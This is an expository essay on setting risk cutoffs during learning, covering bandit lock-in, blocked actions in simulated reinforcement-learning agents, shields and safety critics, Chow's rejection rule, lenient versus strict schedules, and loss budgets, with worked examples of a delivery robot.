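Each of these rules depends only on the current risk estimate, not on what the agent could learn from another trip. Economists showed in the 1970s that even a learner that values information and plans perfectly may never find the better option.

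Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated a shop's choice of price as a **bandit problem**, named after slot machines, whose payouts a gambler can learn only by playing. As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) describe the result in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices and follows the best possible long-run policy may never learn what demand is really like. Economists call this **incomplete learning**. Brezzi and Lai (2000), quoted in the 2019 survey, gave a simple proof for problems with any number of options.

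A small example shows why stopping can be the right decision. Suppose an aisle is either good, with a 1% risk of collision, or bad, with a 20% risk, and the robot at first thinks the two are equally likely. Compared with the detour, a trip down a good aisle gains 1 unit on average, and a trip down a bad one loses 10. Each trip also counts for 1% less than the one before, perhaps because the robot might go out of service. Starting is worthwhile, because if the robot used the aisle until its first collision and then stopped, it would come out about 1 unit ahead on average.

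Now suppose that its first trip ends in a collision. A collision is twenty times as likely in a bad aisle, so the robot's belief that this one is good falls from 50% to 1 in 21, or 4.8%. Imagine, generously, that one more trip would reveal the truth with certainty. If *q* is the belief that the aisle is good, that trip would be worth

*q* × 1 − (1 − *q*) × 10 + *q* × 99 = 110*q* − 10,

where 99 is the discounted value of all later trips down a good aisle. The sum is negative whenever *q* is below 9.1%. At 4.8% even perfect information isn't worth the expected loss, so the optimal learner takes the detour. Its belief then never changes, and neither does its decision.

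The same calculation rules out another trip if the first collision happens on any of the first four trips. The chance of that in a good aisle is 3.9%, so at least 3.9% of perfect planners would abandon a good aisle permanently. Their choice is correct given the information they have. This is compatible with Denrell's result that Bayesian beliefs are correct on average across options, because the planners who avoid bad aisles after a similar collision outnumber those who abandon good ones.

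This argument depends on the discount. If each trip counted for only 0.1% less than the one before, the belief at which perfect information stops being worthwhile would fall from 9.1% to about 1%, so a more patient robot would need much worse luck to give up. The survey cites a proof by Kelly (1981) that in the limit, with no discount, the optimal rule leads to complete learning. For a machine with a limited service life, though, the best policy carries some risk of abandoning a good option.

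Even an optimal learner sometimes excludes a safe action for good, so a designer shouldn't aim to reduce the robot's 15% lock-in rate to zero. The designer should instead work out how much of the 15% comes from sensible stopping and how much from a cutoff that ignores the value of information. The split depends on the stakes.

A short-sighted seller can get stuck at an uninformative price. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, the chance of a sale at price *p* is either 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*, and the seller doesn't know which. At a price of 1, both formulas give a 50% chance.

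If the seller becomes exactly two-thirds confident in the second curve, the price that looks best is 1. The seller then charges that price forever and stays two-thirds confident, however many customers come. The best price is 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second, so the seller loses about 8% of the attainable revenue on every sale if the first curve is true and about 6% if the second is. Harrison and colleagues prove that learning can stall near such a price. They also prove that two modified versions of the policy keep the total expected loss below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive. The seller can start learning again by changing the price slightly, but the robot has no similar option on the detour.

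### When every rejection erases knowledge

In the cases so far, a blocked robot keeps the data it already had. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) examines a case in which each rejection also destroys what the decision-maker has learned.

In their simplest model, a firm employs one junior and one senior worker and sees only their combined output. At the end of each period, it either promotes the junior to the senior post or dismisses them and hires a senior from outside. The firm has already assessed a promoted junior, so it can subtract that person's expected contribution from the total and judge the next junior more accurately. When it hires a senior it hasn't assessed, its ability to judge the next junior returns to its starting level.

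The firm estimates the junior's ability as *k*/(*k* + 1) times the amount by which output beat expectations, where *k* is the number of periods since the last dismissal. Just after a dismissal, *k* is 1, so the estimate is half of that amount. After five periods without a dismissal, it is five-sixths.

Meyer and Zwiebel separate two consequences. The **stock effect** is that a firm with a long record has more to lose from a dismissal, so it lowers its bar and keeps some juniors who look worse than an average outside hire. The **precision effect** is that better information spreads the firm's estimates more widely around the average, so more candidates clear a bar set above the average, but more fall short of one set below it.

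If an outside senior is expected to be at least as able as a new junior, each acceptance provably makes the next one more likely. Two identical firms following the same optimal policy can then differ persistently in how readily they promote, only because of an early dismissal. If outside seniors are expected to be sufficiently worse than new juniors, a run of acceptances makes the next one less likely in at least some situations.

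A fixed cutoff has no stock effect, because the bar doesn't move however much knowledge is at stake. In Meyer and Zwiebel's model, this corresponds to a firm that gives no weight to the future. If the firm's bar is half a standard deviation above the average junior's ability, it accepts 24% of candidates just after a rejection, and this rate rises towards 31% as its record grows. If the bar is half a standard deviation below the average, the rate starts at 76% and falls towards 69%.

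These exclusions are not permanent, since a new candidate arrives every period and always has some chance of passing. The effect of a rejection on the next decision depends on how the typical candidate compares with the cutoff. For example, a robot might judge a new aisle each day and lose its sensor calibration whenever it takes a detour. After a detour, it would fall back on its estimate for an average aisle. If the average aisle failed the cutoff, one detour would make the next more likely. If the average aisle passed, the robot would be more willing to enter the next one but less able to tell whether it was safe.

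## What happened when experimenters varied the cutoff?

In most experiments, a lower cutoff led to fewer accidents and less work done, as expected. But in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues trained simulated agents to cross a slippery bridge, and the agents with the lower cutoff had more accidents per attempt as well as fewer successes.

### The slippery bridge

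Each agent consists of two programs. One learns which moves lead to reward. The other estimates risk and limits the moves that the first can choose from.

The risk estimate for a move is the probability of entering an unsafe square within the next two steps, assuming that the agent then makes whichever move looks safest. The program calculates this backwards, starting by giving unsafe squares a risk of 1. For a move from any other square, it multiplies the estimated probability of landing on each possible next square by the risk of the safest move from there, then adds up the results.

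It then adds a margin for uncertainty and compares the total with the cutoff. The total is

average estimate + √(*C*/(1 − *C*)) × standard deviation,

where *C* is the required confidence that the true risk is no higher than this. At 95% confidence the margin is 4.4 standard deviations, at 50% it is one, and at 10% it is a third of one. Mitta and colleagues lower *C* towards zero as the agent revisits a square, so their rule starts as an upper-bound rule and ends up using the average estimate.

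Lowering *C* can unblock some actions without any new data. The delivery robot's starting estimate for the aisle was 4%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so the aisle would pass a 5% cutoff once *C* fell to about 6%. But an early collision raises the estimate to 7.7%, which would not pass at any *C* because the average alone is above the cutoff.

If no move passes, the agent enters what Mitta and colleagues call "safety mode" and makes the move with the lowest average risk estimate. It therefore relies on the same estimates that led to the block, rather than on a separately designed fallback action.

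The bridge is a narrow passage between unsafe squares on a 20-by-20 grid. At each step the agent tries to move in one of four directions or stay where it is. The attempt succeeds 96% of the time, and otherwise the agent slips in another random direction. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, enters an unsafe square or takes 400 steps. The shortest crossing takes 22 steps. The agent can see unsafe squares up to two steps away, but it must learn how reliable each move is in each square.

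Mitta and colleagues gave the agents one of three priors:

- **No prior knowledge:** five imagined trials of each move, one for each possible outcome, so every outcome starts with a 20% chance.
- **Weak prior:** 16 imagined trials, of which 12 went as intended.
- **Strong prior:** 100 imagined trials, of which 96 went as intended, which matches the true rate exactly.

They also ran a version with diagonal moves, which raises the number of actions to nine. The table gives their results as rates per 100 episodes, averaged over ten agents per setting. A failure means entering an unsafe square.

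| Prior and cutoff | Crossings, five actions | Failures, five actions | Crossings, nine actions | Failures, nine actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior knowledge, 33% | 80.9 | 10.8 | 59.8 | 34.7 |
| No prior knowledge, 1% | 33.7 | 27.9 | 23.3 | 34.9 |
| Weak prior, 33% | 84.9 | 6.4 | 88.9 | 7.8 |
| Weak prior, 1% | 76.9 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Strong prior, 1% | 81.5 | 2.9 | 78.3 | 3.1 |
| Strong prior, 0.33% | 84.3 | 0.2 | 86.0 | 0.4 |
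| No cutoff (ordinary learner) | 27.6 | 66.0 | 24.5 | 74.6 |

With five actions, no prior knowledge and a 33% cutoff, the agents averaged 404.3 crossings and 54.2 failures in 500 episodes. With a 1% cutoff, they made fewer than 30 crossings in the first 500 episodes, so Mitta and colleagues extended the run to 1,500 episodes, over which the agents averaged 506.0 crossings and 417.9 failures. The stricter cutoff raised the failure rate from about 11% of episodes to about 28%.

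A clear reversal occurred only with five actions and no prior knowledge. With nine actions and no prior knowledge, about 35% of episodes failed under both cutoffs, although the stricter one cut crossings from 60% to 23%. With five actions and the weak prior, lowering the cutoff from 33% to 1% reduced failures from 32.1 to 0.5 per 500 episodes and crossings by about 40. With the strong prior, lowering it from 1% to 0.33% reduced failures from 14.4 to 1.1, and crossings rose slightly. Even the badly chosen cutoff was safer than none, since the ordinary learner, which had no cutoff, failed in about two-thirds of its episodes.

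### Why the stricter cutoff caused more failures

An agent with no prior knowledge can't tell a safe move from a dangerous one. Suppose it stands two squares from an unsafe square in a straight line. It initially assumes a 20% chance that any move takes it one square closer and a 20% chance that the next move takes it onto the unsafe square, so it estimates the risk of every move at 4%. All five actions therefore exceed a 1% cutoff, even staying put, which has a true risk of about 0.01%. The agent then goes into safety mode and picks an action at random.

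Suppose the agent picks "stay" and doesn't slip. "Stay" now has six trials on record, and only the imagined one took the agent closer to danger, so its estimated risk falls to 3.3%. The other four actions remain at 4%. All five still fail the cutoff, but "stay" looks safest, so the agent picks it again. After fifteen uneventful repeats, ignoring the margin for uncertainty, "stay" reaches 1% and passes the cutoff, while the untried moves are still at 4%.

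Mitta and colleagues found that one agent chose "stay" on its first visit to a square and on every later visit, so it left only when it slipped. Their map of the run shows far more visits to that square than to any other.

This is lock-in with an unsafe fallback. The delivery robot's detour is harmless, but an agent that waits near an unsafe square can slip into it. An agent directly beside one has a 1% chance of slipping in at each step, or 63% over 100 steps. An agent free to follow its reward estimates can learn to cross in little more than 22 steps, while one in safety mode may stay near unsafe squares for hundreds. The longer exposure and the random first moves probably explain most of the extra failures.

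### Actions that the agent never tried

The weak prior made the 1% cutoff work with five actions, but not with nine. With nine actions and a 33% cutoff, agents averaged 444.7 crossings and 38.9 failures in 500 episodes. With a 1% cutoff they averaged 17.6 crossings and 14.5 failures, so in about 94% of episodes they neither crossed nor failed. The stricter cutoff prevented about 24 failures, but it also prevented 427 crossings.

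Mitta and colleagues suggest that the cutoff may have been too low, and an example shows why it was too low only with nine actions. Consider an agent two squares from a straight edge of unsafe squares. With five actions, only one wrong move takes it closer, and the weak prior gives that move a 1 in 16 chance. Two such slips in a row have a probability of 0.4%, which is below a 1% cutoff. With nine actions, which include diagonal moves, three wrong moves take it closer, each with a 1 in 20 chance. The estimated probability of two slips is then 15% × 15%, or 2.25%, although the true figure is about 0.02%. The agent therefore goes into safety mode as soon as the edge comes into view.

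Mitta and colleagues argue that the algorithm is "working as intended" when an agent never tries some actions because its initial risk estimates for them are above the cutoff. They say that anyone who wants safety during learning has to accept that the agent may never explore everything.

This describes the rule correctly and is a good defence of blocking moves that really are dangerous, but it doesn't justify blocking a move with a true risk of 0.02% under a 1% cutoff. Agents with the strong prior crossed the same bridge 430 times in 500 episodes under a stricter cutoff and failed only 2.2 times.

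A wrong prior can also make an agent safer. With five actions and a 1% cutoff, agents with a weak prior failed 0.5 times on average, while agents with a strong, accurate prior failed 14.4 times. The agents with the accurate prior correctly estimated a 1% risk of slipping into a neighbouring unsafe square, so they walked along the edge. Those with the weak prior estimated the risk at 6.25% and moved one square further away before turning. The overestimate had the same effect as a lower cutoff. When Mitta and colleagues lowered the cutoff to 0.33% for the agents with the accurate prior, their average number of failures fell to 1.1.

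How far ahead the agent estimates risk has a similar effect. In a simplified Pac-Man game with a 33% cutoff, Mitta and colleagues compared looking two steps ahead with looking three. The two-step agent was caught 77 times before winning 75% of its games, and the three-step agent was caught 68 times. The researchers point out that looking further ahead raises every risk estimate, so this may just have worked like a lower cutoff. They also ran only one agent per setting.

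### The exploding bandit

If a risk estimate is pessimistic enough, even a fairly high cutoff can block almost every action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated agent that chooses among ten options up to 25 times. Each option has some of ten possible features, selected at random, and its reward is the number of its features that are valuable, plus random noise. The agent knows which features each option has but not which features are valuable. Each of the 1,024 possible sets of valuable features is a theory, and all theories are equally likely at the start.

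A reward above a fixed limit causes an explosion and ends the episode, so the options with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this setup to represent cases where what a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

They compared four guardrails, each of which blocks an option when its estimated probability of an explosion exceeds the cutoff. The guardrails differ in where that probability comes from:

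- the true theory, which a real system wouldn't know;
- the average over all theories, weighted by how probable each one is given the data;
- a single cautious theory, which is the one where its own probability times the probability of an explosion is largest;
- the worst case among a set of plausible theories.

A number α between 0 and 1 controls the size of the plausible set. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if that theory's probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. At the start all theories are equally probable, so the tenth has a tenth of the combined probability. The guardrail therefore keeps ten theories when α is 0.1, and all 1,024 when α is just below 0.001.

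Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail that used the true theory had almost no explosions at low cutoffs but many at a cutoff of 10%. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent taking a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The guardrail that used the average had no explosions at low cutoffs. At higher cutoffs it had many, and it generally earned less than the guardrail that used the true theory.

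The worst-case guardrail's results depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. Raising the cutoff increased the reward at first, but at 10% the reward began to fall because so many episodes ended early. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, even at higher cutoffs, so both explosions and rewards were low. The guardrail with a single cautious theory was about as restrictive.

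The explosion limit is the expected value of the best option's average reward, about 4.1. Averaged over all theories, an option with three features has about a 2% chance of exploding, well under a 10% cutoff. But in one theory out of eight, all three features are valuable and the chance is 13%, so the guardrail blocks the option if the plausible set includes every theory.

Only options with at most two features would pass, and about 5% of options have that few. In roughly 57% of episodes, none of the ten options would pass at the start. Because an episode ends when the guardrail rejects every option, the agent in those episodes would never make a choice that could rule out the pessimistic theories.

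Intermediate values of α gave results similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is how to limit this kind of overcaution, and they suggest that a mentor could show the agent harmless behaviour.

### Cutoffs on a learned estimate

In a real machine, a neural network usually estimates the risk. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a network called a **safety critic** on an easier or safer version of a task, then used it to block actions while the agent learned a harder one. In one simulated task, a narrow bridge leads straight to the goal between two lava pits, and a longer route goes around them. The agent took the longer route when the cutoff was 0.05 and the bridge when it was 0.2. It behaved the same way in several trials.

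The cutoff controlled how much risk the agent took, but a cutoff of 0.05 didn't mean a 5% chance of falling in. Like Thananjeyan and colleagues' estimate, the critic discounts later falls, and the default discount factor for this task is 0.65 per step.

Srinivasan and colleagues also report that, early in training, the critic predicted that most actions would fail, so it rejected most of the safe ones. Data from early, random behaviour can have a similar effect, because a careful action looks dangerous if reckless ones always follow it. They dealt with this partly by training the critic on recent behaviour under the cutoff. In a test with a simulated four-legged robot, continuing to train the critic during the harder task also gave much higher reward, which they attribute to less pessimistic predictions.

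Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues used one cutoff for handing control to the safety policy and another for handing it back. They measured risk as the number of steps the safety policy would need to return the machine to a stable state, and they tested three pairs of cutoffs on a simulated cart that balances a pole while moving to target positions. When both cutoffs were 30 steps, the agents made no mistakes in any run but reached few targets. When both were 70, they reached more targets but made very many mistakes. Handing control to the safety policy at 70 and taking it back at 30 gave the best balance between reaching targets and avoiding mistakes.

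On a simulated drone, by contrast, equal cutoffs were the safest, and a takeover at 20 steps with a return at 10 made the drone less stable. A gap between the cutoffs therefore doesn't always fix rapid switching.

Even with the best pair for the cart, agents reached only about 70% of the targets on average, compared with 98% for a learner without safety limits. They mostly missed targets near the ends of the track, where the safety policy kept taking over. Some of that caution was surely justified, since leaving the track counts as a mistake.

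### The effect of a poor fallback

The action that follows a block limits how much protection a cutoff can give. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained four safety policies for the cart using the same method with different random seeds, then used each in three runs with the same cutoffs. One safety policy led to no mistakes, while the worst led to more than 25. Every mistake happened after the switch had detected the danger and given control to the safety policy, but too late for that policy to recover. In a typical failure, the risk networks' estimates differed widely just before the mistake, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in those situations.

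*SafeExplorer* (2026) reports how often a recovery policy succeeded after taking over. On two simulated robots with reliable recovery policies, about 100% and 97% of takeovers succeeded. On a third, a four-legged robot called Ant, the recovery policy was weak, and only 70.4% succeeded. With the same recovery policy, the rate rose to 91.3% when the main policy's training also took into account whether recoveries had worked, because the main policy then tended to stay where the recovery policy could still succeed. Each setting had only one training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

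Shithil and Liu advise against improving the fallback through practice on a real machine, because the fallback is needed when the machine is close to failure, and experimenting there can cause damage. The safety guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends only on how accurately the system judges its fallback, and *ProSh* suggests a safety margin that adapts as that accuracy changes.

When every action looks too risky, Srinivasan and colleagues, like Mitta and colleagues, have the agent take the action with the lowest estimated risk. In their tasks this usually steadied the robot, but it also limited the reward the robot could earn for the rest of the episode. The same rule left an agent stranded beside an unsafe square on the bridge, but it worked reasonably well here, probably because the critic had already learned from many failures.

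### Recent experiments with shields

Researchers often call a program that blocks risky actions a **shield**. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned to cross a simulated grid with lava, using either a shield with a cutoff of 1% or 0.1%, or no shield. With either cutoff, they earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. Without a shield, they reached a reasonable reward but had accidents throughout training.

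Nothing like the failure on the slippery bridge occurred, even at 0.1%, probably because the shield could identify safe actions without the agent trying them first. It calculated the risk of every action from a model of the grid before training began.

The problem returns when the shield has to learn its model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared learned shields with one given the true probabilities. Agents generally explored more freely with the shield that had the true probabilities. With two of the learned shields, they reached the goal by following a few narrow paths. High-reward states got more visits and came to look safer than rarely visited states, where the estimates remained uncertain. This is close to Denrell and March's hot stove effect, though the agents did find the goal.

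In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shields that allowed for uncertainty met the required safety level even with few samples, usually by a wide margin, but the agents earned less reward. A shield that used plain estimates often earned high reward but frequently missed the required level when samples were few. With more samples, the difference between the two narrowed, and the cautious shields came close to the results possible with a fully known model.

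*GAINS* (2026) directly varied the pessimism of a robot learning with human interventions. The robot scores each action by its predicted outcomes up to a chosen quantile, so at a setting of 0.1 it considers only the worst tenth of outcomes, and at 0.9 it considers nearly all of them. On a cube-picking task, settings from 0.1 to 0.7 led to similar final success rates, and 0.9 slowed learning. On a box-arranging task, only 0.9 ended below 80% success. The paper attributes this to riskier choices, but notes that too much pessimism can also slow learning. It chooses 0.5 for one task and 0.7 for the other, based on three runs per setting.

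For software agents, the evidence on cutoffs is thinner. *POLAR* (2026) describes a guardrail for language-model agents that use tools. It scores each plan by how well its steps can be undone and admits plans that score at least 0.80. Among 979 admitted plans, only four scores occurred:

| Score | Share of admitted plans |
|---|---|
| 1.000 | 38.0% |
| 0.990 | 29.7% |
| 0.855 | 21.6% |
| 0.810 | 10.7% |

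Raising this cutoff from 0.80 to 0.81 would block none of the admitted plans, but raising it just above 0.81 would block more than a tenth of them, and raising it just above 0.855 would block nearly a third. The counts don't show whether those plans did any harm, and they exclude every plan that the guardrail had already rejected, so a designer can't use them to judge whether a lower cutoff would be safe. The paper notes that it didn't calibrate harm or reward at other cutoffs.

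### What simulated tasks cannot show

Because failures in these simulations did no harm, Mitta and colleagues could let an agent enter unsafe squares more than 400 times and so discover that its cutoff was too strict. Nobody would run that test with a physical robot. Srinivasan and colleagues chose their cutoff during the initial training because adjusting it on the target task would have been unsafe. A cutoff chosen in a simulator may not suit a machine whose risks differ from the simulated ones.

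Simulations on this scale also provide little evidence about rare harms. The weak prior's 0.1% failure rate on the bridge comes from about five failures in 5,000 episodes, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.03% and 0.23%. By the rule of three, showing that a risk is below one in a million would take about three million harm-free trials, and the result would still apply only to the simulator.

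In most of these tasks, the fallback also does little harm. An agent that waits well away from the unsafe squares loses only time, while a patient who doesn't get an effective drug may die of the disease. Experimenters can count missed crossings in a simulation, but the count doesn't show how many missed crossings are as bad as one failure.

These experiments also cannot show how common lock-in is in practice, because the experimenters chose the priors, layouts and cutoffs. On the bridge, they also knew the true slip probability, so they could see that the agent was rejecting safe moves. The operators of a real system usually have only the estimate that caused the block.

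## Where should the cutoff be set when trying an action also teaches?

The delivery robot's designers set its cutoff at 5%. For a single trip, that is right only if the harm from a collision is exactly 20 times the benefit of the short route. Suppose taking the aisle has a benefit of *B* over the detour, and a collision does harm *H*. If the risk of collision is *p*, the aisle's average net benefit is *B* − *pH*, which is positive when *p* is below *B*/*H*. A designer who can put numbers on the benefit and the harm can therefore calculate the cutoff.

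This assumes that the robot still completes its delivery after a collision. If a collision also prevents the delivery, the average gain is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*, and the cutoff becomes *B*/(*B* + *H*). With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 25, the two formulas give similar cutoffs of 4% and 3.8%. The gap widens as the harm gets smaller relative to the benefit, and when the two are equal, the cutoffs are 100% and 50%.

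### Chow's rule

The same ratio determines when a classifier should decline to answer. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct answers in a system for recognising characters, and in 1970 published a general result that researchers now call **Chow's rule**. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state the rule for a classifier that loses 1 for a wrong answer and a smaller amount *c* for declining. It should answer only if its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − *c*. For example, if *c* is 0.2, the classifier should answer only when it is more than 80% sure.

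The robot declines by taking the detour, which loses it the benefit *B*, while a collision loses it *H*. Dividing both losses by *H* gives a loss of 1 for an error and *B*/*H* for declining, and *B*/*H* is the cutoff derived above.

Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are estimated with error, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Charoenphakdee and colleagues avoid the problem by training classifiers to learn only which side of the threshold a probability falls on, because nothing else affects the decision. With a 4% cutoff, for example, the robot takes the detour whether the risk is 10% or 50%.

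*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to choosing treatments, where a program can defer to an expert or a safe default.

### What a trial is worth

Chow's rule treats each decision separately, so it doesn't count how a trip down the aisle also improves later decisions. Suppose a short trip adds 1 and a collision subtracts 25, which makes the single-decision cutoff 4%. The robot considers it equally likely that the aisle's risk is 1% or 9%. A trip gains 0.75 on average if the risk is 1% and loses 1.25 on average if it is 9%. The average risk is 5%, which is above the cutoff, so a robot following the single-decision rule always takes the detour.

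Now suppose the designers let the robot make 50 trial trips regardless. Each loses 0.25 on average, so the trial costs 12.5. Afterwards the robot may keep using the aisle only if it had at most one collision. A safe aisle passes this test 91% of the time and a dangerous one 5% of the time, so the average gain on each later delivery is

0.5 × 0.911 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.053 × 1.25 = 0.308.

At that rate, about 41 further trips repay the trial.

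The 4% cutoff also sets the pass mark. After one collision in 50 trips, the average risk estimate is 2.0%, which is below the cutoff. After two, it is 5.7%, which is above it. The designers have temporarily suspended the cutoff but kept it at 4%.

Longer trials cost more but sort the aisles better:

| Trial trips | Collisions allowed | Average cost of trial | Average gain per later delivery | Later deliveries needed to repay | Net gain over 1,000 deliveries |
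|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 0.21 | 24 | 203 |
| 50 | 1 | 12.5 | 0.31 | 41 | 280 |
| 100 | 3 | 25 | 0.36 | 70 | 297 |

A longer trial can be worthwhile if the robot has a long service life, but even a short one may not be if the robot is due for replacement next month.

The 50-trip trial is also wasteful, because an aisle has failed once the second collision happens. If the robot stops there, it averages about 22 trial trips in a dangerous aisle instead of 50, and 1.9 collisions instead of 4.5. The whole trial then gains 4.7 units on average instead of losing 12.5. So an aisle that fails the single-decision rule can be worth trying even if the robot will never make more than 50 trips down it, as long as it can stop when the evidence turns bad.

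This depends heavily on the prior. If only one aisle in ten were safe, a trial of up to 50 trips that ended at the first collision would lose 9.4 on average, which would take about 267 further deliveries to recover.

### Lenient first

The trial in this example has a fixed maximum length, but a designer could instead recalculate the cutoff after every outcome. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) derives the best way to do this for a decision-maker, such as a lender, who accepts or rejects cases one at a time and sees outcomes only for those accepted. A success earns 1 − *c*, a failure loses *c* and a rejection earns nothing, so the cutoff on the risk of failure for a single decision is 1 − *c*. All cases look alike, and each counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

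What the decision-maker knows comes down to two numbers, the count of cases *n* (real and imagined) and the share of successes *s*. The value of being in that position is the larger of zero, for stopping, and

*s* − *c* + γ × [*s* × (value after a success) + (1 − *s*) × (value after a failure)].

The first part, *s* − *c*, is the single-decision rule, and Chow's rule leaves out the rest. To solve the equation, Wei starts from a very large *n*, where the success rate is practically known, and works backwards. The calculation takes less than a second on a laptop when it starts from 1,000 cases.

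The best policy is a cutoff that starts lenient and tightens towards 1 − *c* as outcomes accumulate. Early on, the decision-maker has a lot to learn, and can keep a good option for a long time but drop a bad one quickly. It has less reason to tolerate a loss later, when it has less left to learn.

The early leniency can be large. With *c* at 0.8, one of the values Wei uses, the long-run cutoff is a 20% risk of failure. Suppose the decision-maker starts with a prior of one imagined success and one imagined failure, which makes the estimated risk 50%. The best policy still accepts the first case if each case counts for 1% less than the one before, but it rejects every case if each counts for 5% less.

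Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, confirms the tightening, works out how fast it happens, and extends the method to cases of different kinds. If there are only a few kinds, the best policy uses a separate cutoff for each. Each kind also has its own effective discount factor, because a trial provides information only about future cases of the same kind. At a discount of 1% per case, a group that makes up a tenth of arrivals has an effective discount of about 9% per case within the group. With the prior above, the best policy would then never accept anyone from that group, although it would at first accept people from a group that made up all the arrivals. This is optimal for the lender, but members of small groups can stay excluded simply because there are few of them.

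Wei tested the policies on synthetic data and on lending and criminal-justice datasets. The policies consistently earned more than the alternatives, and they had no parameters to tune when the number of case types was limited.

Starting with a lenient cutoff doesn't rule out lock-in. When future rewards are discounted, the best policy can still stop accepting for good after a run of failures, as the perfect planner did in the earlier two-aisle example. Wei proves that if the goal is to maximize average reward over an unlimited future, the best policies always keep some chance of accepting. This result has limited practical use because a policy that accepts everybody forever also meets that condition.

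### Strict first

Designers who worry about irreparable harm usually start with a strict cutoff instead and loosen it as evidence grows. Mitta and colleagues did this on the slippery bridge with a rule that required less confidence as the agent revisited a square. Trials of new cancer drugs similarly start with low doses.

The two schedules differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether later gains can make up for an early harm. Suppose an aisle is equally likely to be perfectly safe or so dangerous that a harm is almost certain during the robot's service life. The robot uses the aisle until the first harm and then stops. Ignoring the few good trips before that harm, the robot has an even chance of gaining *B* on each of its *T* remaining trips and an even chance of losing *H* once, so trying the aisle is worthwhile only if *H* is less than *B* × *T*.

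If the robot has 1,000 trips left, each worth 1, it can lose 25 in a collision and still come out ahead by using what it learned. It could never make up for an injury that loses 100,000, because even a perfectly safe aisle would add at most 1,000. The robot therefore has to learn about the risk of injury in other ways, such as from near misses, slower trips or a simulator.

A loss can also be unrecoverable because it worsens the agent's later options. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that an unfamiliar policy may leave an agent in a state from which even its trusted baseline policy performs badly. The agent should then be more careful than the immediate loss alone would justify, because returning to the baseline won't undo the damage.

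The weakness of strict-first schedules is that they need some source of evidence for loosening. Factory inspection solves this by continuing to inspect at every level of strictness. According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ANSI/ASQ Z1.9)*, inspectors move from normal to reduced inspection after ten consecutive batches without a rejection, and to tightened inspection if two batches out of five fail. Five passes in a row under tightened inspection return the supplier to normal. If a good supplier's batches each have a 10% chance of failing tightened inspection, five in a row will pass 59% of the time, so an undeserved tightening usually doesn't last long.

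Even so, manufacturers have complained about rules of this kind. Brown and Rutemiller's *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics of the MIL-STD-105D Sampling* examines an American military standard that critics, especially in Japan, considered too severe on material of acceptable quality. Unlike a blocked robot, though, those suppliers kept getting chances to pass.

### A budget for losses

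Another approach is to limit the total loss and let individual actions be risky. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. The current version is the default option, with an average reward of μ₀ per round. After *t* rounds, the company's **budget** is

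total expected reward so far − (1 − α) × *t* × μ₀,

where α is the permitted loss, here 0.1. The budget must never go below zero. Each round with the default adds αμ₀ to it, and a trial that earns nothing removes (1 − α)μ₀. At a permitted loss of 10%, nine rounds with the default therefore pay for one completely worthless trial. An option that earns more than 90% of the default's reward costs the budget nothing.

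In each round, the Conservative UCB algorithm picks the option with the highest plausible reward. It then calculates a lower bound on what the budget would be after trying that option. If the bound is negative, it uses the default instead.

This schedule is strict at first because using the default must build up a budget before any trial can happen, though the whole budget isn't needed in advance. Wu and colleagues compare their algorithm with a simpler one that uses only the default until the budget is large enough for the worst case of all later learning. Their algorithm adds to the regret instead of multiplying it, as the simpler one does. The added amount is roughly inversely proportional to α, so halving the permitted loss about doubles it. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If an adversary picks the rewards, their guarantee is weaker, and halving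 the permitted loss about quadruples the added regret.

In simulations, the default had an average reward of 0.5, one alternative was better at 0.6 and three were worse at 0.4. With a permitted loss of 10%, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as an algorithm with no limit. A third algorithm, which had to meet the limit only by the final round, also did very well because it could explore early, but it broke the limit in the early rounds. Whether a harm is recoverable depends partly on who bears it. A company with plenty of cash could absorb early losses, but one that runs out of money in the first month can't wait for profits in the second year.

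Suppose the delivery robot's detour is worth 4 per delivery and a successful trip through the aisle is worth 5, so the short route still gains 1. With a permitted loss of 10%, the robot must average at least 3.6 per delivery, and each detour puts it 0.4 above that requirement. If the robot has to assume that a trial trip will end in a collision, the trip is worth −20. That is 23.6 below the required average, so the robot needs 59 detours to offset it. If the designers can rule out any collision risk above 9%, the trip is worth at least 2.75 on average. That is at most 0.85 below the requirement, which takes just over two detours to offset.

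Unlike a fixed cutoff, a budget thus lets the robot try the aisle again after enough detours.

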